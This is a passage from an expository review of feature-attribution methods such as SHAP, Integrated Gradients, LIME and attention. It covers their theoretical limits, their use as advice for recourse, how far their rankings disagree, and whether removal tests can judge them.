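A gradient may be a poor guide to real changes, though, because they are not infinitesimal. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, separate three things that "zero importance" can mean for a model: the output never depends on the feature, it does not depend on the feature near x, or its slope at x is zero. Each implies the next, but not the reverse. For example, the function (t − 1)² has a slope of zero at t = 1, yet moving t away from 1 by any amount changes the output. Raskutti and colleagues advise against benchmarking methods together unless they are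 known to target the same meaning.

Some researchers have responded to the theorem by designing methods that do not meet its premises. *Prospector Heads* (2024), which introduces an attribution method for large models, cites the theorem as a reason for not requiring scores to add up to the prediction. The proof therefore does not apply to this method, but that alone does not make its scores informative, since the output of an edge detector, which ignores the model entirely, need not add up to the prediction either.

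### Whether trained models behave better

One objection is that the theorem describes a worst case. A single problematic pair of models is enough to establish the bound, and training might seldom produce anything like model B. Bilodeau and colleagues concede that their theorem doesn't show how often training produces such models, and they ran experiments to find out.

Bilodeau and colleagues repeatedly trained a neural network to high accuracy on datasets including a table of wine-quality measurements and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They computed SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores for various features, then compared the scores with whether the network's output near the input was increasing or decreasing, and whether it was flat or varying. The resulting pairs of sensitivity and specificity lay close to the line for random guessing. On that line, a cutoff that flags 70%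 of the features a network responds to also flags 70% of those it ignores.

Some of the tests were right more than half the time, but so is guessing when one answer is more common. If a network is flat in 80% of cases, always answering "flat" is right 80% of the time. The scores did not improve on this kind of guessing. For anyone who works with ordinary networks, this result is stronger evidence than the theorem, because nobody designed these networks to defeat an attribution method.

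A model trained on lending data also behaved like B. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) trained XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, to predict who would repay a loan. One rejected applicant was using 99% of the available credit. The model would have approved this person at 66% or at anything below 50.4%, but not at 55%. Another applicant had a monthly income of 4,100, and the only change in income that would have led to approval was a decrease of at least 581. Decision trees are prone to such jumps, so these cases may be rarer in smoother models.

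Still, the reply is correct that extra knowledge about a model can make its attributions more reliable. If the output always rises with a feature, then SHAP and Integrated Gradients never give that feature a negative score when its value is above the baseline. The sign of a nonzero score is then reliable, and models A and B could not both be candidates. But the user has to know that the model is monotonic, and the scores do not show this. A different use of SHAP provides some encouraging evidence. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports that, in one trained language model, SHAP scores for internal features were far better than chance at locating a sentiment signal that experimenters had inserted.

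### Scores as directions for change

People who receive an explanation of a rejected application may read the scores as advice to raise the features with positive scores and lower the others. This can fail even for a linear model. *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product* (2026) gives the example f = x₁ − x₂ with a baseline of (0, 0). At the input (1, −1), each feature contributes +1 to the output of 2, so Integrated Gradients gives (1, 1). Yet raising both features equally leaves the output unchanged. The attribution describes the contributions correctly, because x₂ raised the output by being below its baseline. A reader who knows the baseline can work out that x₂ should go lower still, but a reader who has only the scores cannot.

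Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, ask whether a better method could produce scores that are safe to follow. They want the method to be recourse sensitive, meaning that whenever a person can reach a sufficiently better outcome by moving at most a distance δ, the scores point towards such an outcome. They also want it to be robust, meaning that the scores change continuously with the input, so that nearly identical applicants do not receive very different advice.

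They prove that for some continuous models, no method can do both. The function f(x) = x² illustrates the idea of the proof. Suppose a person wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can change x by at most 2.

1. Moving right by 2 changes the output by (x + 2)² − x² = 4x + 4, which is at least 1 only when x ≥ −0.75.
2. By symmetry, moving left works only when x ≤ 0.75.
3. A recourse-sensitive score must therefore be negative for x below −0.75 and positive for x above 0.75.
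4. A continuous score that goes from negative to positive passes through zero somewhere between these points. There the person could succeed by moving either way, but a score of zero points nowhere.

SmoothGrad has this fault. Its score for x² is 2x, so it indicates no direction at x = 0. Integrated Gradients is also continuous, so it must fail on some models too, and Fokkema and colleagues show that it can point in the wrong direction. For f(x) = exp(−x²) with a baseline of 0, its score is negative everywhere except at 0. Someone at x = 2 who wants a lower output and can move by 1 needs to move right, but the negative score points left.

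Fokkema and colleagues give a more practical example, inspired by one author's failed attempts to get a photograph accepted for a Dutch transport card. They imagine a website that rejects portraits when the person and the background are too similar in brightness. If their average brightness is equal, the gradient methods give every pixel a score of zero, even though darkening the background would make the portrait acceptable.

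The conflict arises whenever some people need to change their inputs in one direction, others need to change theirs in the opposite direction, and a group in between can do either. This affects most non-trivial models. Linear classifiers can avoid it, as can any model whose set of acceptable inputs is convex, because each input then has a single nearest acceptable input.

How much the result matters depends on the value of robustness. Fokkema and colleagues say that recourse should take priority where the two conflict, and a person in the middle group might not mind that a near neighbour receives the opposite advice, provided both sets of advice work. They also suggest replacing the single list of scores with a set of all the directions that would help. The explanation for the portrait would then be that either darkening or lightening the background would help. This is close to replacing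 attribution with a report of what happens when each change is tried.

### Asking the model repeatedly

Bilodeau and colleagues' alternative is to evaluate the model many times at inputs relevant to the question. To find out whether a feature matters near x, set it to n random values between xⱼ − δ and xⱼ + δ and check whether the output ever changes. If the model is constant there, the test never raises a false alarm, so its specificity is 1. If the model varies, the test misses this only when every random value lands where the output happens to be unchanged. They assume that the output never changes more than L times as fast as the feature, which prevents a variation from hiding in an extremely narrow spike. With ε for the size of variation that the user cares about,

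sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

For example, if 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, then 44 evaluations give a sensitivity of 0.99. More evaluations bring the sensitivity as close to 1 as the user likes. In the worst case, no amount of computation can do this for a test based on Integrated Gradients.

The number of evaluations needed rises steeply when a question involves several features at once. Testing every combination of just three values for each of 10 features takes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 evaluations, and each additional feature triples that number. A photograph has many thousands of pixels, so nobody could test every combination. The method is therefore better suited to specific questions, such as whether a watermark in one corner matters, than to an open-ended search for what the model is using.

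Cheon and colleagues apply direct querying to loans. US law requires lenders to give rejected applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision, and many lenders choose the features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores. Cheon and colleagues instead give each feature a responsiveness score, which is the share of permitted changes to that feature that would lead to approval. In their illustration, an applicant aged 24 has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve the applicant with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor always leads to approval, so that feature scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant cannot change it.

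They compared the two approaches on three lending datasets, listing up to four features per person. The table shows results for logistic regression, as percentages of all rejected applicants.

| Dataset | Could win approval by changing one feature | SHAP listed such a feature | LIME listed such a feature | SHAP, changeable features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity loans (FICO) | 41.0 | 22.7 | 7.3 | 29.7 |
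| German credit | 74.2 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 34.9 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 72.4 | 53.2 | 34.5 | 66.9 |

On the home equity data, 77.3% of SHAP explanations contained no feature that could change the outcome. That figure overstates SHAP's failure, because 59% of the applicants had no such feature to find. Among applicants who had one, SHAP listed one about 55% of the time. Responsiveness scores always list one when it exists, but only because they select features by this criterion.

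These failures are also not evidence that SHAP misdescribed the model. Logistic regression is linear before its final conversion to a probability, and attributions are easy to get right on linear models. Age may have contributed most to a rejection. SHAP failed as a guide to recourse because it does not account for which features people can change, or whether any possible change is large enough to reverse the decision.

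### Queries need a chosen intervention too

The strongest reply to this view is that direct querying still involves the kind of choices that make attributions hard to interpret. In model B, setting the feature to 0 lowers the output by 1, while setting it to 0.5 raises the output by 0.5. These two direct queries support opposite conclusions about whether the feature's present value raises the output. The user has to decide which change matters, just as users of Integrated Gradients have to choose a baseline. A badly chosen change may also create an input that would never occur in practice.

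Responsiveness scores also depend on such decisions. They weight every permitted change equally, however hard it would be for the applicant, and experts have to specify which changes are possible. Cheon and colleagues treat their constraints as a minimum, so the scores may overstate what people can achieve.

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should state such choices openly, specifying the exact quantity a study estimates and the class of interventions that would reveal it. They also warn that an effect found under the tested conditions may not extend to others. They are mainly concerned with the internal workings of language models, where it is often unclear what an intervention has changed. Input features are easier to study because running a deterministic model on a specified new input gives the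 exact answer for that case, leaving uncertainty only about untried cases.

Untried combinations of inputs can be important, such as when two inputs can replace each other. On the home equity data, 36.8% of rejected applicants could get approved only by changing two or more features together. With 43 features, there are 903 pairs and 12,341 triples, each with many possible values.

A sensible compromise would be to use attributions to choose which features to query. The queries would show whether a high-scoring feature has any effect, but they would miss any feature left off the shortlist, and model D's only feature might be left off. In the home equity data, a shortlist of SHAP's top four features would have left out every useful single change for about 45% of the people who had one.

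## How far the rankings diverge, and what rank correlation can show

Jain and Wallace treated attention's low correlation with other methods as a warning about attention. That warning would be weaker if the other methods also correlated poorly with one another. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues checked this by comparing LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP with one another and with attention.

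### Five methods on two text classifiers

They trained three copies each of a BiLSTM, the recurrent network from Jain and Wallace's study, and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on each of five datasets. SST-2 contains sentences about films and IMDb contains whole film reviews, which the network labels positive or negative. In SNLI and MultiNLI, the network predicts whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, and in Quora it predicts whether two questions mean the same thing. For 500 test examples per dataset, they ranked the words by each method and calculated Kendall's tau between the rankings.

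The mean tau between methods was 0.43 on the BiLSTM and 0.11 on DistilBERT. On average, two methods therefore put about 71% of word pairs in the same order on the BiLSTM but only about 55% on DistilBERT, compared with 50% by chance. These means leave out DeepLIFT with DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients with GradientSHAP, because the two methods in each pair share most of their algorithm. The last column of the table below averages the eight remaining pairs. Each cell gives the BiLSTM figure first and the DistilBERT figure second.

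| Dataset | DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients | DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP | Mean of the eight less similar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.87 → 0.05 | 0.87 → 0.45 | 0.66 → 0.10 |
| IMDb | 0.73 → 0.14 | 0.86 → 0.48 | 0.66 → 0.11 |
| MultiNLI | 0.50 → 0.22 | 0.62 → 0.50 | 0.36 → 0.18 |
| SNLI | 0.25 → 0.10 | 0.58 → 0.56 | 0.22 → 0.10 |
| Quora | 0.29 → 0.06 | 0.62 → 0.60 | 0.23 → 0.06 |

On SST-2, the BiLSTM was right 82.6% of the time and DistilBERT 84.2%, so a worse model does not explain the fall there. Neely and colleagues also report that methods agree less on pairs of texts than on single texts. That is clearly true of the BiLSTM, but with DistilBERT the methods agreed no more on the film datasets than on the others.

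On DistilBERT, only closely related methods still agreed moderately. Tau was 0.45 to 0.60 between DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP, and 0.39 to 0.55 between Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP. These pairs agreed mostly because they share a calculation, and this kind of agreement adds the least support under the convergence argument.

Attention's mean tau with the other methods was 0.18 on the BiLSTM and 0.17 on DistilBERT. On DistilBERT, attention agreed with the other methods slightly more than they agreed with one another, so anyone who rejects attention for its low correlations would have to reject those methods too.

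The tau between two methods depends heavily on the experimental set-up. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) used the same two architectures but reported a tau of 0.35, not 0.87, for DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients on SST-2 with the BiLSTM. In the same study, DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP gave identical rankings on the BiLSTM but had a tau of only 0.16 to 0.28 on DistilBERT. Both studies found much lower agreement on DistilBERT than on the BiLSTM. But DistilBERT has only 67 million parameters, and these results do not show whether agreement would rise or fall in the far larger language models now in use.

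Some correlations are negative. Ali (2026), in *Rigorous validation of graph-based network analysis reappraises biologically coherent ADHD-associated transcriptomic modules*, trained a network with attention between related genes to recognise ADHD from gene activity in the blood of 76 people. Over 475 genes, attention had a Spearman correlation of −0.22 with SHAP and −0.35 with permutation importance, which is the loss of predictive performance when one gene's values are shuffled between people. SHAP and permutation importance correlated at 0.27. The network did not predict significantly better than networks trained on shuffled labels, so it had little performance to lose, and permutation importance may have been mostly noise. The comparison with SHAP is less affected, because SHAP can describe what a model computes even when the model predicts poorly.

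### What practitioners count as disagreement

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Nearly all thought score sizes were not comparable between methods. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. One participant described a loan denial where bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

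Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The first four use only each method's top k features, those with the largest absolute scores. The last column gives each measure's expected value for two unrelated rankings of seven features with random signs, when k is 5.

| Measure | What it calculates | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k that both methods include | 0.71 |
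| Rank agreement | Share of the top k that both include at the same rank | 0.14 |
| Sign agreement | Share of the top k that both include with the same sign | 0.36 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share of the top k that both include with the same rank and sign | 0.07 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's rho over chosen features | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order | 0.50 |

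These chance values matter because COMPAS, one of the main datasets, has exactly seven features. It contains records of criminal defendants and scores for their risk of reoffending. With k at 5, Krishna and colleagues found higher feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement than rank or sign agreement, but unrelated rankings would show the same pattern.

The study applied six methods, including plain gradients, to several models. On COMPAS, gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but methods in one pair disagreed strongly with those in the other. The first pair measures sensitivity and the second measures contribution, so much of the disagreement was predictable from the formulas. Ten of the 15 possible pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants.

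On news articles, they set k to 11, a quarter of the average number of words. Rank agreement was mostly below 0.1, which they interpreted as disagreement on over 90% of the top features. But rank agreement is a very strict measure. Suppose two methods rank 44 words identically, except that one moves the last word to first place. Every word's rank changes, so rank agreement is 0, but Kendall's tau is still 0.91.

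On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions of the picture, and 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the difference came from the size of the features. That may be right, but the two comparisons also used different methods, and LIME and KernelSHAP are closely related.

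In a separate study, they showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations of COMPAS predictions. Each pair compared two methods on the defendant for whom their rankings correlated best, yet 68% of answers were that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. Participants then said which explanation they would rely on and why. The most common reasons were that one method was better in general, for example because its paper was newer or its theory stronger (33%), that one explanation matched their intuition, and so seemed more plausible (32%), and that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%).

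Fourteen participants had met such conflicts in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving the conflict, and two proposed measuring faithfulness. The first two groups, 12 of the 14 people, are the basis for the paper's figure that 86% of practitioners relied on arbitrary rules or did not know what to do.

### What else can lower a correlation

The order of unimportant words with scores near zero is mostly noise, as Jain and Wallace acknowledged, yet each pair of these words counts as much in Kendall's tau as a pair that includes an important word like "superb". Jukić and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." One method scores the first six words from 0.01 up to 0.06 and "great" at 1.00. The other scores the first six from 0.06 down to 0.01 and "great" at 0.80. Tau is −0.43, although both methods score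 "great" far above every other word.

They recommend Pearson's correlation instead, which uses the scores themselves and is 0.99 in this example. In their experiments it was consistently higher than tau. On SST-2 with DistilBERT, for instance, the average over all pairs of methods was 0.28 by Pearson and 0.15 by tau. They take the gap as a sign that tau punishes trivial differences. But the two statistics have different scales. For normally distributed scores,

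τ = (2/π) · arcsin(r)

so a Pearson correlation of 0.28 corresponds to a tau of 0.18 without any such problem. Attribution scores are rarely normal, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that most of the gap comes from the change of scale. Agreement on DistilBERT is weak by either statistic.

*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of whether open language models can help explain closed ones, also reports that attributions near zero make Spearman's rho less stable than Pearson's correlation. But switching to Pearson's does not always give a higher correlation. In one comparison that ignored the attributions' signs, rho was 0.49 and Pearson's correlation was about 0.33.

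Another remedy is to give the top of the list more weight. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) does this with a measure called rank-biased overlap, though it studies methods that trace a prediction to training examples instead of input features. Cutting the list at k has its own risks. In Ali's study, attention's top 20 genes included none of the top 20 from SHAP or permutation importance, and the SHAP and permutation lists shared only two genes. Two random lists of 20 from 475 genes would share fewer than one on average, so neither result differs much from chance.

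Ali also reports that attention's correlation with permutation importance fell from −0.35 to −0.57 when the comparison was limited to each method's top 100 genes. If this comparison pooled the genes in either top 100, even two unrelated rankings would have a correlation of about −0.58, because a gene that enters the pool by ranking high on one list will usually rank lower on the other.

Including the scores' signs can also change the correlation. For the linear classifier, it lowered tau from 0.33 to 0. Schwarzschild and colleagues give an example of two sets of scores that have a Spearman correlation of 1 when ranked by absolute size, but a Pearson correlation of −0.83 when the signs are included.

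Two methods can agree across many cases and still rank the features differently in each one. In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) take one feature at a time and correlate two methods' scores for it across many inputs. Suppose the model is f = x₁ + x₂, where x₁ averages 0 and x₂ averages 2. For the input (1, 2.5), a zero baseline gives scores of 1 and 2.5, while using the averages as the baseline gives 1 and 0.5, which reverses the ranking. Yet the two scores for x₂ correlate perfectly across inputs, because they always differ by 2.

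In Koenen and Wright's simulations, most methods other than plain gradients correlated strongly with the known effects of each feature when the inputs were centred on zero. They conclude that the methods disagree mainly because they use different baselines. This is convincing for their simulated data, in which the features' effects simply added up, but they did not test interactions between features, which are another source of disagreement. Their measure also ignores any constant shift in a feature's scores. Such a shift can change the answer for a loan applicant who asks which feature mattered most, because answering that requires comparing scores between features.

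Plain gradients did badly on this measure, with correlations around zero, but well on another. When only 10 of 20 features affected the outcome, all linearly, gradients separated them from the other 10 almost perfectly. A linear effect has the same gradient for every input, so the gradient can't show how the feature's contribution varies from input to input, but it still shows that the feature has an effect.

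### If there is one true ranking

Suppose each prediction has a single true ranking of the features, T, and two methods give the rankings A and B. Kendall distance, d, is the share of feature pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders. Without ties, Kendall's rank correlation is τ = 1 − 2d.

1. If A and B put a pair of features in opposite orders, T can match only one of them. It must differ from A or from B on that pair.
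2. Counting over all pairs gives the triangle inequality, d(A, B) ≤ d(A, T) + d(B, T).
3. Replacing each d by (1 − τ)/2 gives

τ(A, T) + τ(B, T) ≤ 1 + τ(A, B)

The result also holds with ties if tied pairs count as neither agreement nor disagreement, which is how *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (2021) defines tau. Since the result holds for every example, it also holds for averages over examples.

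If two methods' rankings, A and B, have a tau of 0.11, the DistilBERT mean, their correlations with T can add up to at most 1.11, so the lower of the two is at most 0.555. A method with a tau of 0.555 still puts 78% of feature pairs in the right order. Both methods can reach this limit at once if T is the ranking halfway through the shortest series of swaps between neighbouring features that turns A into B. Alternatively, one method could match T perfectly while the other has a tau of only 0.11.

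Spearman's rho gives a looser limit. It is the cosine of the angle between two lists of ranks after the average rank is subtracted from each. The best T for both methods lies halfway between them, so the worse method's correlation with T is at most √((1 + ρ)/2). For Ali's −0.35, that is 0.57, so both methods could be moderately accurate even when their correlation is clearly negative.

These limits apply to the complete ranking, including the words that hardly matter. In the Rashomon example, the worse method's tau with the true ranking is at most 0.285, whatever the true ranking is, although both methods correctly identify "great" if the model used that word.

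High agreement gives no matching assurance. The tau of 0.87 between DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients on SST-2 allows both to be almost perfect, but also allows both to be nearly the reverse of T. The triangle inequality does limit how far apart the two methods' accuracies can be:

|τ(A, T) − τ(B, T)| ≤ 1 − τ(A, B)

When the two methods' rankings have a correlation of 0.87, their correlations with T differ by at most 0.13. If someone has tested one method by other means, the result therefore applies approximately to the other. Without such a test, both methods may be wrong.

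### If there is no single true ranking

Jukić and colleagues explicitly state the premise that a trained model can have only one importance ranking for a decision, so when methods disagree, at least one must be unfaithful. They acknowledge that using agreement as a test assumes most methods are close to the truth, which they cannot verify.

Neely and colleagues reject the premise that faithful methods should agree. They argue that a ranking captures only a small part of what a model does, so many different rankings may be equally faithful. Different rankings may also be equally plausible. People can usually name the few words that make a review positive but have no clear order for the rest, and if two words together create a contradiction between sentences, it is not obvious which matters more. Judging methods by agreement would imply that at most one of the five is close to the ideal on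 DistilBERT, and Neely and colleagues would rather give up the test than accept that conclusion. In their view, rank correlation shows only whether two rankings are similar, unless the true ranking is known from another source.

Leave-one-out and Integrated Gradients can both be exact and still give opposite rankings when inputs can replace each other. A result from Jukić and colleagues suggests that something similar happens in practice. They sorted test examples by how easily the network learned to classify them. Agreement between methods was lower on easy examples, where the average Pearson correlation ranged from 0.24 to 0.34 across the four datasets, than on ambiguous ones, where it ranged from 0.36 to 0.50. They suggest that easy examples contain so much evidence for the label that small changes barely affect the prediction. If so, a low correlation on easy examples need not mean that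 any of the methods has failed.

Sarpong and Commey go further and call the question of which of two differing methods is correct "usually ill-posed", but a more definite question can restore a true ranking. If a user wants to know how far deleting each word alone would lower the output, leave-one-out gives T by definition. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients had a tau of 0.05 on SST-2 with DistilBERT, so at least one of them has an average tau of no more than 0.525 with T. The same limit holds for any other question whose answer is a single ranking. Each method may be right about its own question, but when both are used for the same purpose, at least one is a mediocre guide, and the correlation does not show which.

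Differences in what the methods measure don't explain every disagreement, either. GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP are both meant to approximate Shapley values, yet the mean tau between them was 0.47 on the BiLSTM and 0.09 on DistilBERT. Neely and colleagues conclude only that the two are not interchangeable. But if both used the same baselines, they were meant to approximate the same values, and at least one of them must have done so poorly on DistilBERT.

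## Whether removal tests can say which attribution is right

When two attribution methods rank the features differently, a removal test compares them by deleting the features that each ranks highest and measuring which deletion changes the output more. The result depends on which features the tester removes, how many, and what replaces them.

### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity

Let R be the set of features that an attribution ranks highest. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three common tests:

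comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(x with only R)

infidelity = average over changes I of (φ₁I₁ + … + φ_dI_d − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

DeYoung and colleagues introduced comprehensiveness and sufficiency in 2020 for text classifiers, where f is the probability of the predicted class. A good attribution should have high comprehensiveness, because deleting the words a prediction depends on should lower its probability. It should also have low sufficiency, despite the name, because keeping only those words should leave the probability close to its original value.

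Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses the scores themselves. The tester subtracts a random change from the input, predicts from the scores how far the output will fall, and squares the error, so lower is better. The formula multiplies each score by the size of the change. This treats scores as effects per unit, so scores that represent total contributions need converting first.

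These tests conflict even on the three-input model f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) + 0.2 · x₃ at (1, 1, 1), where x₁ and x₂ can replace each other. The table uses a baseline of zero and breaks ties in favour of x₁.

| Selected | Methods that select it | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | Integrated Gradients, Shapley values, DeepLIFT | 0.2 | 0 |
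| x₃ | Saliency, leave-one-out | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| x₁ and x₂ | Integrated Gradients, Shapley values, DeepLIFT | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| x₁ and x₃ | Saliency, leave-one-out | 0 | 0.2 |

If each method selects one feature, Integrated Gradients does better on sufficiency and leave-one-out does better on comprehensiveness. If each selects two, the results reverse. A researcher could therefore make either method score better by changing either the test or the number of features.

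Infidelity does not determine which attribution is right, because it depends on which changes the tester chooses. If the tester deletes one feature at a time, the leave-one-out scores (0, 0, 0.2) have an infidelity of 0 and the Integrated Gradients scores (0.5, 0.5, 0.2) have an infidelity of 0.17. If the tester deletes x₁ and x₂ together half the time and x₃ alone the other half, Integrated Gradients has an infidelity of 0 and leave-one-out has 0.5.

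Shanklin and colleagues prove that all three tests can conflict at once by constructing a four-input model and three attributions for it, each of which ranks first on a different test. Switching on an input never lowers the model's output, so the conflict does not require the model to behave strangely.

### Inputs the model never saw

Deleting words also produces text unlike anything in the training data. Cutting a review to a fifth of its words may lower the model's output because the resulting text is strange, whichever words remain.

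Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) discuss this problem in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argue that for a single trained model, changing the input clearly causes the fall, but it is unclear why the model gives the output it does for an unfamiliar input. In their example, BERT learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary, and a tester then replaces each word with a marker that stands for a hidden word. The sentiment training never included the marker, so BERT's output for it depends largely on accidents such as random starting weights. Every score measured against that output depends on the same accidents, whereas people expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from data.

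This is a problem for anyone who treats the result as evidence of how the model processes ordinary sentences, but not for someone who only wants to know what the model does when a word is removed, because the test measures exactly that.

Hase and colleagues used five methods to remove random words from inputs to BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa. Accuracy usually fell least when they blocked the model's attention to the words or replaced them with the hidden-word marker. With BERT on SST-2, setting the words' embeddings to zero lowered accuracy by up to 10.5 percentage points more than the marker did. Filling the gaps with likely words and averaging over the possibilities gives the most natural text, but its accuracy was regularly more than 10 points below that of the best option. Accuracy is an imperfect measure of how strange the altered inputs are, though, because the likely words may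 themselves express an opinion.

### Retraining on altered inputs

Hooker and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to solve the problem by training new networks on the altered inputs. Their procedure, remove-and-retrain, has three steps:

1. Score the pixels of every image with one attribution method.
2. Delete the highest-scored pixels from each image.
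3. Train a new network of the same design on the altered images and measure its accuracy.

A large fall in accuracy suggests that the method found informative pixels. On this test, many popular methods, including Integrated Gradients, did no better than random scores. Only certain methods that combine maps from several noisy copies of an image did better.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, raise two objections. Each attribution method gets its own retrained network, which makes the comparison less fair. The pattern of deleted pixels can also reveal the class. If a method accurately highlights a bird, deleting the highlighted pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, from which the retrained network can learn to recognise birds.

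Remove-and-retrain can also give a correct attribution a low score when features duplicate each other. In Janzing and colleagues' example, x₁ and x₂ are always equal and the model uses only x₁. A network retrained without x₁ would lose no accuracy, because it could learn from x₂. The test measures how much information the deleted features add to the rest of the data, which may differ from how much the original model relies on them.

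Hesse and colleagues instead fine-tune a single network. They divide images into patches and blank out one random patch in half of the training images. Because the choice of patch doesn't depend on the image or the attribution method, its position gives no information about the class, and the same network can be used for every comparison. Fine-tuning ResNet-50 raised its accuracy from 76.1% to 76.9% on intact images, and from 41.9% to 54.0% on images missing the patches whose deletion did the most damage. The loss from deletion therefore shrank from about 34 points to 23. Perhaps a third of the original loss came from the network's unfamiliarity with blanked-out patches, though it may also have learned to rely less on any single patch.

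They then compare each patch's attribution with the fall in output when they remove only that patch. This is a leave-one-out test, so it gives no credit for identifying two patches that can replace each other.

Hase and colleagues applied a similar remedy to text. They doubled each training batch by adding copies of the inputs with 50% to 95% of their words removed at random. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but raised accuracy on inputs with missing words by up to 22.9 points. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, they searched random selections of words for the one with the highest comprehensiveness. The best selections averaged 55.8 points on ordinary models and 31.6 on the models trained with missing words. Much of the ordinary models' higher score probably reflected how easily unfamiliar text changes their predictions. The remedy is of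 little use for explaining a model already in use, since it produces a different model.

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, a model that learns from the start of training by restoring randomly hidden words. They use the marker for a hidden word as the baseline for Integrated Gradients. By their definition, an attribution is faithful only if its scores predict the effects of interventions and the model was trained on interventions of that kind.

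Training on hidden words meets the second condition for replacing a word with the marker, but it does not guarantee that the scores predict the effect. Integrated Gradients also measures slopes at blends of the marker's embedding and the word's embedding. Madsen and colleagues describe these blends as states the model was trained on, but the training they describe uses only whole words and whole markers, which are the two ends of the path between the embeddings.

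### Fluent replacements and random baselines

Another remedy is to replace words with fluent text without changing the model. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, trained separate language models as editors. They hid the 10% of words that an attribution method ranked highest and used an editor to fill the gaps with text meant to change the classifier's answer. If the answer stayed the same, they hid another 10%, up to half the text. They regarded the method that needed the fewest changes as the most faithful.

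Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh counted a sentence as unfamiliar if the classifier assigned it a lower likelihood than 99% of the original sentences. For a version of the language model Gemma trained to follow instructions, erasing words from SST-2 sentences made 20% to 81% of the sentences unfamiliar, depending on which of three attribution methods chose the words. Replacing the words with a marker made over 90% unfamiliar, while only 1% to 11% of the editors' sentences were unfamiliar. For Gemma fine-tuned on SST-2, less than 3% of sentences were unfamiliar with any kind of replacement. They conclude that fine-tuning makes models more resilient to altered text. Fine-tuning might instead just make a model's own likelihoods worse at detecting strange text.

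The editors do more than delete words. Replacing "superb" with "dreadful" removes evidence for a positive label and adds evidence for a negative one. An editor can also insert "not" into a gap left by an unimportant word, so the test partly measures which positions make it easy to reverse a sentence's meaning.

In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) accept that removing words makes the text strange, so they compare it with equally altered text. They keep only the 20% of words that a method ranks highest, and compare the result with 50 random selections of the same size. The win rate is the share of random selections that preserve the prediction less well than the method's selection. They tested attention and gradients on seven language models and four English datasets, and removed the other words either by deleting them or by replacing them with text from other examples.

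With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations had a win rate below 50%, which the paper calls "anti-faithful". Only two of these were below 40%, so most were close to chance. In one clear failure, a gradient attribution for "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" picked "a" and "movie" and lost to every random selection.

The verdict sometimes depended on how words were removed. When Llama 3.2 judged whether one sentence implied another, the win rate for attention was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement text. For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, it was 77.3% and 77.5%. Large gaps were unusual on short texts, where the median gap was 1.7 points. On long film reviews, the win rate was usually higher with replacement text. The two versions of the test measure different things, because replacement text can contain evidence for another answer, which the selected words must outweigh. After deletion,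 the selected words only have to be enough by themselves.

Basu and Chakraborty also checked whether more plausible attributions had higher win rates. On the sentence-pair task, they measured plausibility by how much each attribution overlapped with the words people had marked as important. The correlation between this overlap and win rate was below 0.04 in absolute value for all three models they examined. This supports the view that plausibility and faithfulness are separate, although noisy win rates would also pull the correlation towards zero.

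### Keeping the same number of words

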